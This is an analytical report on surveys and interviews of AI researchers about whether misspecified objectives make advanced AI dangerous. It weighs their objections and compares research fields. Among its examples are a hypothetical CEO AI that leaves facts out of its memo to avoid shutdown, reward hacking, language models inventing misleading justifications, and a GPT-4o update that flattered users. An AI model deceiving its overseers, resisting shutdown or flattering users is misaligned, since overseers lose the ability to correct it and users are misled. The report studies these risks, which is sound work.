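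Researchers can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. In the same survey, 43 per cent of participants had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the textbook name for choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data, which many of them presumably do in their work. Although 63 per cent had little or no knowledge of instrumental convergence, 51 per cent agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Some of those who agreed may have worked this out for themselves, and others may have found it plausible when they read it in the questionnaire.

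Field's figures are even less direct evidence about misspecified objectives. A reinforcement learning engineer could have spent years correcting reward functions without calling this work on "the alignment problem", and someone else might know the phrase from a newspaper. The 33 per cent therefore measures contact with the safety literature better than it measures experience with misspecified objectives.

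### Leading questions

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys have usually objected to the questions about extinction, but some of their objections also apply to Russell's argument. O'Donovan and colleagues say the framing of the 2023 survey undermines the value of its findings, because asking for the probability of a catastrophe leaves researchers no room to describe risk in other ways. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes other critics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions, objecting that some of them told respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it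 would happen.

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, answered these and other criticisms in an October 2025 Q&A. According to AI Impacts, half of the 2023 respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the questionnaire mentioned extinction, even as an example. AI Impacts also asked about the chance of extinction or similar outcomes in four slightly different ways. The median answer was 5 per cent for three of the wordings and 10 per cent for the fourth.

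Larger changes in wording can greatly change the answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a post on a discussion forum, cites a 2023 study in which people gave a median chance of human extinction of 5 per cent when they answered in percentages. The median was 1 in 15 million when they saw examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen this effect only once. She adds that a person who believed the chance was 0.0001 per cent would probably enter 0 or 1, so it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5.

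Her defence is weaker for the three questions on Russell's argument, because four versions of an extinction question cannot show what respondents would have said if they had read a good rebuttal as well as the summary.

UCL's open question avoids this fault, but it presumes that respondents are worried about something. Only 1.4 per cent wrote that nothing worried them. The team's outlook had more influence later, when it coded alignment and existential risk separately and mentioned only existential risk in its abstract. Field's outlook affected his choice of terms. He describes the results as a gap in "safety literacy", but a specialist in algorithmic fairness could probably choose four terms from her own area and find a gap too.

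### Who answers

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that AI Impacts should also have included conferences on AI and ethics in its survey. She had ignored her own invitation and suspected that people who get less e-mail or have a stronger wish to be heard were more likely to reply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

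Researchers who are worried about AI may be more likely to reply to surveys about it. Grace concedes that members of the AI safety community probably are, but only 10.3 per cent of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. She also found that respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance of extinction or a similar loss of human power, the same as the whole group. This is good evidence that committed activists did not produce the result. It doesn't answer the complaint about leading questions, though, because people who have barely thought about a subject may be the easiest to lead.

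Grace thinks the UCL survey is weaker in most relevant ways. She compares its 4 per cent response rate with her own survey's 15 per cent. She also objects that UCL reported no attempt to measure how non-respondents differed, was not transparent about how it selected researchers, and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

The comparison of response rates is a little unfair, because her 15 per cent includes everyone who answered anything, while the 4 per cent includes only the answers that UCL kept. Of the people contacted, about 14 per cent reached the last question of AI Impacts' survey and 5.3 per cent finished UCL's, which is still a large difference. The complaint about transparency applied to UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey. O'Donovan and colleagues have since described their selection in some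 detail. They say they kept only completed questionnaires from people who had ticked a consent box, but they do not explain why this excluded 1,058 completed questionnaires.

UCL's broader sample includes some of the people Mitchell thought AI Impacts had missed. But an unpaid questionnaire about responsibility and the public's role in AI might appeal most to researchers who already care about social questions, and they might be less likely to put alignment first. The team acknowledges some self-selection is likely but does not estimate its effect.

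Most respondents to both large surveys are academics, and people at the leading companies may think differently. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth. Twenty of the 25 identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, though they knew it was the subject of the interview. None of UCL's 51 categories covers automated AI research.

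Field's sample is the easiest to fault. His consent form said the survey would assess familiarity with "AI safety concepts", so people who knew nothing about the subject had a reason not to take it. He also recruited safety researchers directly, and they made up about 9 per cent of the sample. Among the academics alone, 70 per cent had little or no knowledge of instrumental convergence, compared with 63 per cent of the full sample. For the alignment problem, the share was slightly lower among academics, at 30 per cent compared with 33 per cent.

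### Funding and forecasting

AI Impacts has received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and increasingly sees AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, told Scientific American that some people in AI are uncomfortable with the movement's focus on existential risk. Grace replies that her team has little reason to please anyone because funding for this kind of work has been easy to find. Much of the money raised specifically for the survey goes to respondents, to encourage a representative group to reply.

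In all three surveys, funding is more likely to have affected which questions the researchers asked than which answers they got. British public research bodies funded UCL's survey through a project called Public Voices in AI, and the paper concludes that there should be more dialogue with the public. Field's fellowship supports AI safety researchers, and he concludes that experts need to learn more about AI safety. Both conclusions would have been easy to predict from the funding, though that doesn't make them wrong.

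The objection to forecasting is that researchers have no special ability to predict the distant future. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis before giving a number. Grace largely agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, but she defends collecting them because they disprove the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. She also argues that governments have to act on somebody's guesses about the future, and that a large, fairly well-informed group often guesses better than whichever official is in charge.

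This objection seriously weakens the extinction percentages as measurements of the risk. It hardly affects the 54, 4.0 or 33 per cent, because researchers don't have to predict anything to say what they think is important, what worries them most or which terms they know.

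## Why do researchers accept or reject the argument?

In interviews from early 2022, AI researchers who rejected the argument about misspecified objectives gave five common reasons. Only one was that designers will not make serious mistakes. In the other four, researchers accepted that objectives will be wrong, at least for a while, but denied that this is dangerous.

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University, interviewed 97 researchers in February and March of that year. Of these, 55 called the argument valid at some point, 40 never did, and 2 gave no usable answer. The AI Impacts surveys reached far more people but didn't collect respondents' reasons for their views on Russell's argument.

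### How the interviews worked

Gates found 92 of the researchers by e-mailing people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS and ICML in 2021. *Interviews*, the project's website, describes these 92 as randomly selected, but Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5 per cent of those e-mailed replied. The e-mail offered payment and did not mention AI safety, so it probably attracted sociable people with time to spare more than people already worried about AI.

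Gates chose the other five individually. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) describes them as generally more senior and as having thought unusually hard about alignment. The whole group of 97 was mostly academic, with an average age of about 31, and included 38 PhD students.

Gates asked each researcher to imagine a "CEO AI", a system that could plan for a company and run it. Its owner tells it to maximise profit, but also to try not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. Gates explained that engineers already struggle to turn human values and intentions into mathematics that a system can optimise, and that they might continue to. Gates then asked what the researcher thought of the argument that "highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended them to" and that "this is dangerous".

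Those four words make the answers harder to interpret, because someone might believe that systems will miss their designers' intentions but doubt that this matters much. Of the 95 researchers who answered, 58 called the argument invalid at some point, but only 40 never called it valid, so at least 18 said both. The headline figure of 58 per cent counts everyone who said both as accepting the argument. If only those who never called it invalid count, the share is at most 39 per cent.

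### Who accepted it, and how far to trust the count

Of the interviewees, 76 per cent had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 who accepted the argument, 30 had not heard of alignment, and interviewees who knew the term were only slightly more likely to accept the argument than those who didn't. So people can find the argument persuasive without knowing the literature it comes from, as Field's survey also suggested. Academics who accepted it tended to work at somewhat higher-ranked universities, but the analysis compared so many pairs of variables that a few would look related by chance.

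People could also accept the argument for reasons other than Russell's. In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), an anonymous computational neuroscientist "completely" agrees with it, mainly on the grounds that neither a society nor a company could agree on what the objective should be. Russell's problem arises even for one designer who knows what she wants, because she still has to write down everything she cares about.

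The count depends heavily on the tags that readers attached to passages in the transcripts. One person did most of the tagging. Gates helped and made occasional corrections but did not check every tag. The tagging was not blind, so knowing a researcher's answer to one question could have influenced how a reader interpreted a vague answer to another.

Gates also skipped some questions when a researcher seemed uninterested or frustrated. This hardly affects the alignment question, which nearly everyone answered, but it matters for other questions. Only 55 people answered the question about whether they would work on alignment, and Gates was less likely to ask those who had rejected the argument.

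The interviewer's own views may have mattered more. Gates belonged to the AI alignment community, presented a case for the argument before asking about it, and later told the neuroscientist that one of their ideas was "ahead of the game". People paid for a friendly conversation may agree more readily than they would in an anonymous questionnaire. The 58 per cent therefore measures how many researchers will accept the argument at least briefly when someone sympathetic explains it. This figure is close to the 54 per cent who, in 2023, called Russell's problem at least very important after reading a summary of it.

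### What each objection denies

*Interviews* lists the five common reasons for disagreement. They make different claims about specification errors.

| Objection | Will designers make specification errors? | Why there is little danger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary development will solve the problem | Yes, for now | Developers will have fixed them before systems become very powerful |
| Humans are misaligned too | Yes | Society already copes with people who have the wrong goals |
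| Testing will catch failures | Yes | Developers will find them before release |
| Nobody will design the objective that way | No, or not serious ones | The dangerous objective will never exist |
| Perfect alignment is not needed | Yes, always | A small gap does little harm |

Gates thought the conference authors had generally reasoned less carefully than the five people chosen individually. Many of the conference authors were hearing the question for the first time, so a fair test of their objections has to draw on people who have had longer to think.

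### Ordinary development will solve the problem

A company that sells a CEO AI wants it to run companies well. An AI that cheated staff or hid losses would be a bad product, so competition should push developers to make systems that do what their owners want, whether or not anyone calls that work alignment. Developers should also get some warning of problems. A cleaning robot's goals and abilities develop together, so its makers would probably notice that it ignored an elderly resident long before it was clever enough to do anything worse.

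AI Impacts spoke with four researchers who expected AI safety to be solved "by default". *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, a newsletter issue by one of the four, summarises their shared views. All were fairly unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk and thought sudden leaps in AI ability unlikely. They were also more hopeful about solving the problem later, when people would know more about it and have evidence from powerful systems.

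The anonymous neuroscientist accepted the alignment argument but offered some support for this view. Researchers could improve AI for a time without understanding it, the neuroscientist said, but "once you hit a wall, things come back to interpretability", the study of what goes on inside a trained network. If better performance eventually requires better understanding, commercial research will produce some of the knowledge that safety needs.

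But the neuroscientist also gave two reasons why this might not happen soon. Companies earn a great deal from small gains over their competitors, and most conference papers report that a method beats its rivals without examining what the system has learned. This points to the best reply to the objection, which is that ordinary development corrects mistakes that cost companies money but may leave alone, or even reward, mistakes that customers like. For example, a recommender that optimises clicks at the expense of its users' well-being can succeed commercially as long as nobody measures their well-being.

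The answers grouped under this objection varied widely, and some may have meant only that other people would work on the problem, not that it would go away by itself. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, which expresses relatively little concern about some other dangers, states flatly that AI safety "will not be solved on its own".

More recent evidence partly supports the objection, since even Marklund and colleagues accept that designers could usually fix past reward hacking. However, laboratories were still reporting such failures in 2026, and developers may have less time to fix them in future. Most of the leading researchers interviewed in 2025 about automated AI research considered it a severe and urgent risk. If AI systems speed up their own development, a method that depends on having time to notice and correct mistakes will work less well.

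### Humans are misaligned too

On one view, the danger from an AI with slightly wrong goals is roughly limited to the harm that badly motivated people already do, because societies have thousands of years of practice at restraining people with slightly wrong goals. Managers chase bonuses and officials protect their departments, yet companies and governments mostly function, because they have audits, courts, elections and competitors.

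David Duvenaud, a statistics professor who works on deep learning, told Gates in *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2022) that he wondered why people in AI safety did not talk more about runaway governments and social movements. He considered them "as dangerous as they need to be to permanently ruin human civilization". But he did not offer this as a reason to dismiss AI risk. He described his own worries about AI as fairly mainstream among safety researchers, and he expected AI to make political control easier.

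Duvenaud's explanation of why tyrannies have not already won weakens the objection. He said tyrannies are incompetent, so things eventually break down and people get some room to live. A highly capable AI would be dangerous because it lacked that weakness. He also pointed out that civilisation still needs people to run it. A dictator needs soldiers and clerks, who can refuse or do the job badly, whereas the owner of a software worker can copy it. The checks that limit human misbehaviour depend on no one being much more capable than everyone else, and on everyone needing other people.

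Like the objectors, the neuroscientist compared AI with human institutions, but reached the opposite conclusion. Corporate and governmental structures already abuse people all over the world, the neuroscientist said, so an effective AI working within them would not solve the problem.

In Gates's interviews, 17 people said they were more worried about misuse than about misaligned AI, and 11 thought AI less dangerous than other large-scale risks. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* still had similar priorities in late 2025. Those results are a reason to work on human misbehaviour first, but not to think that a misspecified objective in a very powerful system would be harmless. A misaligned government with misaligned AI would presumably be worse than either alone.

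### Testing will catch failures

Engineers test-fly an aircraft before it carries passengers. Likewise, nobody would hand a real company to a CEO AI that had exploited its staff in a simulated one. Developers can also deliberately look for problems by provoking reward hacking in small systems, trying a remedy and measuring whether the hacking stops. Anyone who watched the boat go round in circles in the boat race could see the fault. Some optimists expect researchers who find a broken system to stop and correct it, rather than just patch it and release it again.

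All this makes testing very useful, but the objection holds only if tests catch almost every dangerous error. Suppose developers make 200 dangerous errors over ten years and tests catch 99 per cent of them. About two errors still reach the public. That is an excellent result if each leads only to an expensive recall, but not if either could cause a catastrophe. Two people can agree about how good the tests are and still disagree about the risk because they have different ideas of the worst case.

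A test is also a proxy, because it measures only what its designers thought to measure, under conditions they thought to include. The neuroscientist gave the example of image classifiers that score well on tests but give bizarre answers when someone alters a picture very slightly, in a way that would not fool a person. This made the researcher suspect that such systems are "not really doing what we think they're doing". But the classifier may have learned a good objective badly, so the example shows a weakness of testing more than a specification error.

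A capable system might also have a reason to pass a test dishonestly. In Gates's next question, the CEO AI must send people a one-page memo before carrying out any big plan. It notices that certain facts make them shut it down, so it leaves those facts out. Nobody gave it a survival instinct, but it has an instrumental incentive to avoid being shut down, because it cannot maximise profit once it is switched off. Of the 91 people who responded, 55 at some point accepted that such incentives would arise and be dangerous. Some of those who rejected the argument replied that people, or other AI systems, would oversee the AI, but the memo was itself a form of oversight.

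The electricity-grid agent imagined by Marklund and colleagues also cheated its tests, but both stories are hypothetical. Real language models have shown a milder problem. *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI*, an optimistic essay by a researcher who helped train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, reports that the models sometimes invented a series of misleading justifications when questioned about inconsistent answers. This matters even if the models were not trying to hide anything, because questioning a system is one of the easiest ways to test it.

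A case from April 2025 partly supports both sides. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after the update did well in most tests, although a few expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The updated model flattered users excessively. Testing before release had missed the problem, largely because OpenAI had no test for flattery at that stage, but users noticed it and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. This is good evidence that developers can recover from an error that millions of people can see. It is much weaker evidence that they can recover from errors that stay hidden or do permanent harm before anyone notices them.

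### Nobody will design the objective that way

The examples in this debate can sound silly, because no sensible owner would tell an AI only to maximise profit. The neuroscientist raised this objection to the story of the memo, saying that the outcome was "very dependent on the objective function that you select". It seemed "pretty ridiculous" to the neuroscientist to have a robot CEO maximise profit instead of happiness within the company or across the population.

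The researcher immediately qualified this. They could imagine many pathological cases even with happiness as the goal, and they compared the problem to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, simple rules that keep going wrong in his stories. They said that simple objectives have pathological consequences when a system applies them on a very large and complicated scale, and that the number of small unintended effects explodes.

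Someone also has to decide how to measure "happiness." If the owner uses a staff questionnaire, the AI can raise the score by making staff happier, by firing the unhappy ones, or by telling everyone that low scores lead to closures. The obviously bad objective has been replaced by one that seems reasonable but still leaves things out, as the score in the boat race did.

Defenders of the objection can reply that developers no longer have to write the objective by hand, because a system can learn what people want from their choices and comments. Duvenaud doubted that this would be enough, because the system has to optimise a reward it never observes and can't rule out that people are mistaken, lying or unable to express something important. He mentioned that it is hard to learn preferences from behaviour when people make mistakes. For example, a system that watched a distracted driver crash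 might infer that she wanted to crash.

The GPT-4o update also shows how reasonable a faulty objective can look. OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sounds like a sensible way to learn what users want. The company did not intend to reward flattery, but it later said the new reward had probably weakened another that had been keeping flattery in check.

This is the weakest of the five objections, at least in its simple form. It assumes that a careful person would avoid specification errors, but care alone does not provide the enormous amount of information that the theorem by Marklund and colleagues requires.

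A better version of the objection is that nobody will build a machine that single-mindedly maximises one fixed objective. The theorem wouldn't apply to a system that asked questions, settled for a good enough result or remained unsure of its goal. But someone has to choose to build systems that way, and Russell recommends uncertainty about the goal because he thinks his argument is right. A researcher who makes this objection therefore agrees with him about the danger and expects other people to take his advice.

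### Perfect alignment is not needed

The word "exactly" in Gates's question sets a very high standard. No employee does exactly what the employer intended, and most people would be delighted with an assistant that got things 95 per cent right. *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI* says that the work on helpful, harmless and honest models leaves out several vital parts of the alignment problem, but its author would be "pretty happy" with an AI that always shut down on command and never caused a catastrophe. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* goes further and claims that humanity can survive a superintelligence that is not aligned at all.

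Duvenaud answers this with his favourite analogy. He said that primates once produced something "very slightly smarter than them, and very slightly unaligned", namely humans. Monkeys now have no say in what happens to them. People mostly bear them no ill will, but use the jungle for other things. In this analogy, a small difference in goals becomes serious once the difference in power is large enough.

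The household robot from earlier, which divides ten hours between cleaning (c) and care (k), helps to show when each side is right. Suppose the designer remembers to include care but gives it slightly too little weight:

reward = c^0.6 × k^0.4

The robot gets the highest reward by cleaning for six hours and caring for four. The true value, √(c × k), is then about 4.9, only 2 per cent below the best possible. Optimising harder doesn't change this, because cleaning for more than six hours would lower the robot's reward. When the designer left care out of the reward altogether, the true value fell to zero.

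An imperfect objective can therefore be almost harmless or fail completely, however close it looks to the right one. A slightly wrong weight may do little harm, but a missing item may lead to complete failure if the system optimises hard and the item uses resources that the system could put to other uses. People who say that perfect alignment is unnecessary seem to expect most of the remaining errors to be mild. That may be true of errors that designers know about, since they can adjust a weight, but they can't give any weight to something they have forgotten.

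This objection fits the evidence on current AI systems better than the other four do, because people find language models useful every day despite their imperfect objectives. But the bound that Marklund and colleagues proved for very capable agents counts against it, so the objection becomes less secure as systems improve. It also usually assumes that people can switch off a system that goes wrong. Instrumental incentives make that doubtful, so anyone who rejects the alignment argument on these grounds needs a separate reason to believe that shutdown will work.

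### What researchers objected to in 2016

Six years before Gates's interviews, researchers gave quite different criticisms. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked how far people's concerns about AI came from misunderstandings of the research, and invited respondents to describe the most important misunderstandings. Of the 118 people who answered the first part, 74 described at least one. One person sorted the replies into categories and another checked them. Some replies went into more than one category.

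| Misunderstanding, according to respondents | Number, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Underestimating how far away AGI is at the current rate of progress | 13 |
| Thinking AI will control people or be in conflict with them | 11 |
| Overestimating the state of the art in other ways | 10 |
| Underestimating the distance to general, open-ended abilities | 9 |
| Expecting humans to become obsolete | 7 |
| Being too influenced by fiction | 7 |
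| Expecting AI to be human-like or sentient | 6 |
| Thinking AI will go outside its programming | 5 |

Grace (2017), in *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?*, thought that the three categories about distance and the state of the art expressed basically one view. In her reconstruction, the impressive examples of AI were a large fraction of what it could do, it often failed at slight variations on them, and it could handle only very well-specified problems. If that is right, a badly specified objective produces a system that is useless but not dangerous.

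No category in the published table covers the objection that testing would catch bad objectives or that imperfect ones would be good enough. The closest is the complaint that people expect AI to go outside its programming, but that does not address Russell's argument. Russell worried that a system would follow a faulty objective too well, as the boat that circled the lagoon did while staying within its programming.

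The contrast with 2022 does not prove that researchers changed their minds, because the questions were different. Gates explained one argument and then asked about it, while AI Impacts asked about "people's concerns", which, as Grace noted, could mean anything from Russell's mathematics to newspaper stories about killer robots. In the same 2016 survey, two-thirds of respondents called Russell's problem at least moderately important, so at least some of them were probably objecting to the newspaper stories.

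Grace suspected another misunderstanding, this time by the researchers. She had a weak impression that many people in AI take it for granted that nobody should worry about something decades before it is likely to happen. They therefore assume that anyone worried about AI expects it very soon, and reply that it is a long way off. She also accepted that machine learning researchers probably knew the state of the art better than she did, so she tentatively concluded that general AI was further away than she might have thought. The researchers' forecasts later moved towards an earlier date.

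Doubts about AGI still mattered in 2022. Gates defined AGI loosely as AI with the cognitive abilities to replace all current human jobs, and 73 of the 97 interviewees said at some point that it would happen. Those who thought it never would were less likely to accept the alignment argument, which is reasonable, since the argument is about systems they didn't expect to exist. Most people who accepted the argument expected AGI, but so did many who rejected it.

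The responses give no support to the idea that researchers rejected the argument mainly because the danger was remote. If that were the main reason, acceptance should have fallen steadily as their forecasts lengthened. But people who expected AGI within 50 years and people who expected it to take more than 200 years both accepted the argument more often than those who said 50 to 200. Only nine people were in the group expecting the longest wait, so this pattern could easily be chance.

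## Does awareness depend on research field?

In Gates's interviews, 57 per cent of computer vision researchers never called the alignment argument valid, compared with 30 per cent of reinforcement learning researchers. The difference could be chance, since each percentage is based on only about 19 people. A real gap is plausible, though, because reinforcement learning researchers write reward functions and see systems exploit them.

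There is better evidence that field affects whether researchers have heard of AI alignment than that it affects whether they worry about it. So far, researchers' belief in AGI has predicted worry more reliably than their field has.

### What the interviews found in each field

Gates's team assigned each interviewee to a field twice, once from the interviewee's description of their work and once from the interests listed on their website and Google Scholar profile. The table uses the second set of labels, which the team thought was more accurate. As before, anyone who ever called an argument valid counts as having accepted it. The shutdown argument concerns AI systems' instrumental incentives to avoid being switched off.

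| Research field | People (approximate) | Never accepted the alignment argument | Never accepted the shutdown argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 6 | 67% | 33% |
| Natural language processing | 11 | 58% | 45% |
| Computer vision | 19 | 57% | 47% |
| Mathematics or theory | 16 | 56% | 44% |
| Computational neuroscience or biology | 9 | 50% | 44% |
| Applications or data analysis | 19 | 42% | 42% |
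| Optimisation | 13 | 38% | 46% |
| Robotics | 8 | 38% | 50% |
| Deep learning | 25 | 35% | 32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 19 | 30% | 42% |
| Near-term safety and related | 17 | 18% | 29% |
| Inference | 9 | 12% | 22% |

Across all fields, 42 per cent never accepted the alignment argument and 40 per cent never accepted the shutdown argument. "Inference" presumably means statistical inference. "Near-term safety and related" is a broad label that covers privacy, security, robustness, fairness and interpretability, along with the few people who worked on long-term safety.

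The rows add up to 171, but they cover only about 90 interviewees, so the average interviewee appears almost twice. Someone who uses reinforcement learning to teach robots to recognise objects could appear under reinforcement learning, robotics and vision.

### How much of this could be chance?

In a group of 19, each person is worth about 5 percentage points, so the 27-point gap between vision and reinforcement learning comes down to about five people. If the two groups were separate random samples, the standard error of the gap would be

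√(0.57 × 0.43 / 19 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 19) ≈ 0.155

or 15.5 points. A rough 95 per cent interval is 27 plus or minus 1.96 × 15.5, which runs from −3 to 57. The true gap could therefore be twice as large as the one Gates found, or there could be none. A study would need about 50 people in each field to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real gap of 27 points.

The gap also nearly disappears on the shutdown argument, which 47 per cent of vision researchers and 42 per cent of reinforcement learning researchers never accepted. Perhaps experience with rewards helps people see that objectives go wrong but doesn't help them judge whether a machine would resist being switched off. Alternatively, the 27-point gap may have been mostly due to chance.

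Some of the other rows deserve even less trust. The 12 per cent in inference is a single person.

The choice of field labels made a large difference to the result for deep learning. When the team used interviewees' own descriptions of their work, 55 per cent of the deep learning researchers never accepted the alignment argument, compared with 35 per cent when it used labels from online profiles. These percentages describe rather different groups, because only 10 people had described their work as deep learning, while about 25 had profiles that mentioned it. The results for the fields at the centre of the comparison changed less. Vision went from 62 to 57 per cent, and language processing, reinforcement learning and near-term safety each changed by one point. This is mildly reassuring, although many of the same people must have contributed to both sets of figures.

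Gates's team also calculated the correlation between belonging to each field and accepting the alignment argument. Only the correlation for near-term safety was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.024. This means that a link at least this strong would appear 2.4 per cent of the time if there were none. But twelve independent tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance about a quarter of the time. That figure is only approximate here because the fields overlap. It is also unsurprising that people who work on AI safety take an argument about AI safety seriously.

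### Which fields had heard of alignment?

Research field predicted whether interviewees had heard of AI alignment better than it predicted whether they found the argument convincing. Having heard of AI alignment correlated with working in inference (0.38) and reinforcement learning (0.29). Both correlations remain significant under a much stricter threshold that accounts for testing twelve fields. Optimisation researchers were somewhat less likely to have heard of it (−0.21), but that correlation is not significant under the stricter threshold.

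The pattern for the broader term "AI safety" was partly similar. Reinforcement learning researchers were again more likely to have heard of it, and people in applications or data analysis were less likely. Vision researchers were the least likely when the team grouped interviewees by their own descriptions of their work.

Some caution is still necessary because the team examined more than 350 pairs of variables. Chance alone would make about 18 look significant at the usual threshold, and 26 did. The links between field and having heard of alignment are among the strongest of the 26, so they are more believable than most.

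### Field comparisons in larger surveys

AI Impacts' 2022 survey also allows a comparison between fields. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, splits the survey's respondents by speciality but calls that part of the work "quite rough". Gates had very quickly assigned the specialities by hand, and the post's author kept only the first one for each person. The post compares specialities on support for more safety research and on the share of people who gave various disasters at least a 5 per cent chance, but not on the questions about Russell's argument. Its summary draws conclusions about experience, sector and education, but none about field.

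In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) reviewed those charts together with the interviews and concluded that researchers in inference and reinforcement learning tended to be more sympathetic to arguments about AI risk, while those in optimisation and computer vision tended to be less interested in alignment. The pattern was more complicated for language processing, theory and near-term safety. Gates was trying to decide whom to approach about alignment research, and a weak hint may be good enough for that. But the findings are poor evidence, and Gates warned that the field analyses were "chaotic and should not be trusted". The two datasets are also not fully independent, since Gates did the sorting for the AI Impacts data too.

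In the main text on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues compare respondents by seniority, region of education and how much they had thought about AI risk, but not by field. They did ask which area of AI respondents had worked in longest, and they published the anonymised data, so a much larger comparison may be possible.

They also cite a 2022 survey of 327 researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences, in which 36 per cent agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Researchers in this field look sceptical in Gates's table, but a large minority were evidently worried. The survey covered only one field, so it cannot show whether researchers elsewhere were more worried.

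The UCL survey had enough respondents to compare research fields. O'Donovan and colleagues found them through papers in artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language processing. However, when the researchers tested which factors were associated with each worry, they included gender, sector, optimism, attitudes to the public and belief in AGI, but not research field.

### Do sector and seniority matter?

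University and company researchers gave similar answers in Gates's interviews. Among the academics, 44 per cent accepted both the alignment and shutdown arguments, and the share in industry was slightly lower.

Two readings of the 2022 AI Impacts charts conflict on whether academics or people in industry were more concerned about AI. According to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, academics were significantly more concerned about existential risk, while people in industry were significantly more concerned that humans would be unable to control AI. Gates reads the same charts as showing more concern in industry on both questions.

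Severin Field asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. Academics averaged 3.27 and industry researchers 3.57, a difference that chance could easily produce in a sample of that size. Safety researchers averaged much lower, at 1.57, but there seem to have been only seven of them, since all nine averages he gives for that group are multiples of one-seventh.

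In the much larger UCL survey, researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Hype was the main worry for 7 per cent of them, compared with 4 per cent of researchers in universities. O'Donovan and colleagues report no such difference for alignment. These surveys give no consistent sign that working for a company makes a researcher more or less worried about wrong objectives.

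The results for seniority conflict too. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, researchers with five years' experience or less saw greater risks than more experienced researchers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes. Age made no clear difference in Gates's interviews, though more senior researchers were more likely to have heard of alignment.

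Gates also reports that interviewees who accepted both arguments had a higher average h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has written. But a few very highly cited people can raise an average substantially. When the team ranked everyone by h-index, which limits the influence of such people, the link with acceptance was not statistically significant, so it is too early to conclude that better researchers are more worried.

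The result for university rank is stronger. Among 67 academics, those at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments (correlation 0.37, p ≈ 0.002). For the alignment argument alone, the correlation was 0.28. The reason isn't known, but academics at leading universities may hear more about alignment from colleagues or have more freedom to take speculative arguments seriously.

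### Expecting AGI

Researchers have directly examined only two of the likely explanations for differences between fields, and the evidence for both is correlational. One is that people in some fields expect AGI more than people in others, and the other is that people in some fields know the safety literature better.

Vision researchers in Gates's sample were less likely than others to say that AGI would ever happen, with a correlation of −0.33. People who thought it would happen were more likely to accept the alignment argument, with a correlation of 0.28. Suppose vision researchers doubted the argument only because they doubted AGI. The link between working in vision and accepting the argument should then be roughly the product of the two correlations:

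−0.33 × 0.28 ≈ −0.09

With a correlation of −0.09, vision researchers in a sample like this one would be about 11 percentage points more likely than everyone else to reject the argument. In fact, 57 per cent of them rejected it, compared with 38 per cent of the rest, a difference of about 19 points. Doubts about AGI could therefore account for roughly half of the difference, but the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from none to all.

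Expectations about when AGI will arrive may also help explain the scepticism in language processing, where Gates's team classed nobody as expecting AGI within 50 years. But the team also classed nobody in optimisation as expecting it that soon, and optimisation researchers rejected the alignment argument slightly less often than average.

The UCL survey gives much firmer evidence that belief in AGI and worry go together. Among roughly 2,800 people, 5 per cent of those who believed AGI was inevitable worried about existential risk or alignment, against 1 per cent of doubters. With that many people, chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. The doubters' more frequent complaints about hype don't explain it either. If those extra complaints had displaced other worries in proportion, the 5 per cent would have fallen only to about 4.6.

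Whether belief in AGI causes the worry is less clear. Believers were also more likely to name privacy (5 per cent against 2 per cent), and there is no obvious reason for expecting AGI to make people worry more about personal data. Some other difference between the groups may explain both results.

### Knowing the safety literature

Researchers who know more about AI safety tend to be more worried. In Field's survey, familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, which means that familiarity is associated with only about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. Differences look larger in other comparisons. Among people who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the others.

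The safety researchers in the sample account for some of that gap, but not all of it. Even if all seven knew the term and none agreed with the statement, the share agreeing among the others who knew it would be between a fifth and a quarter, still well below 41 per cent.

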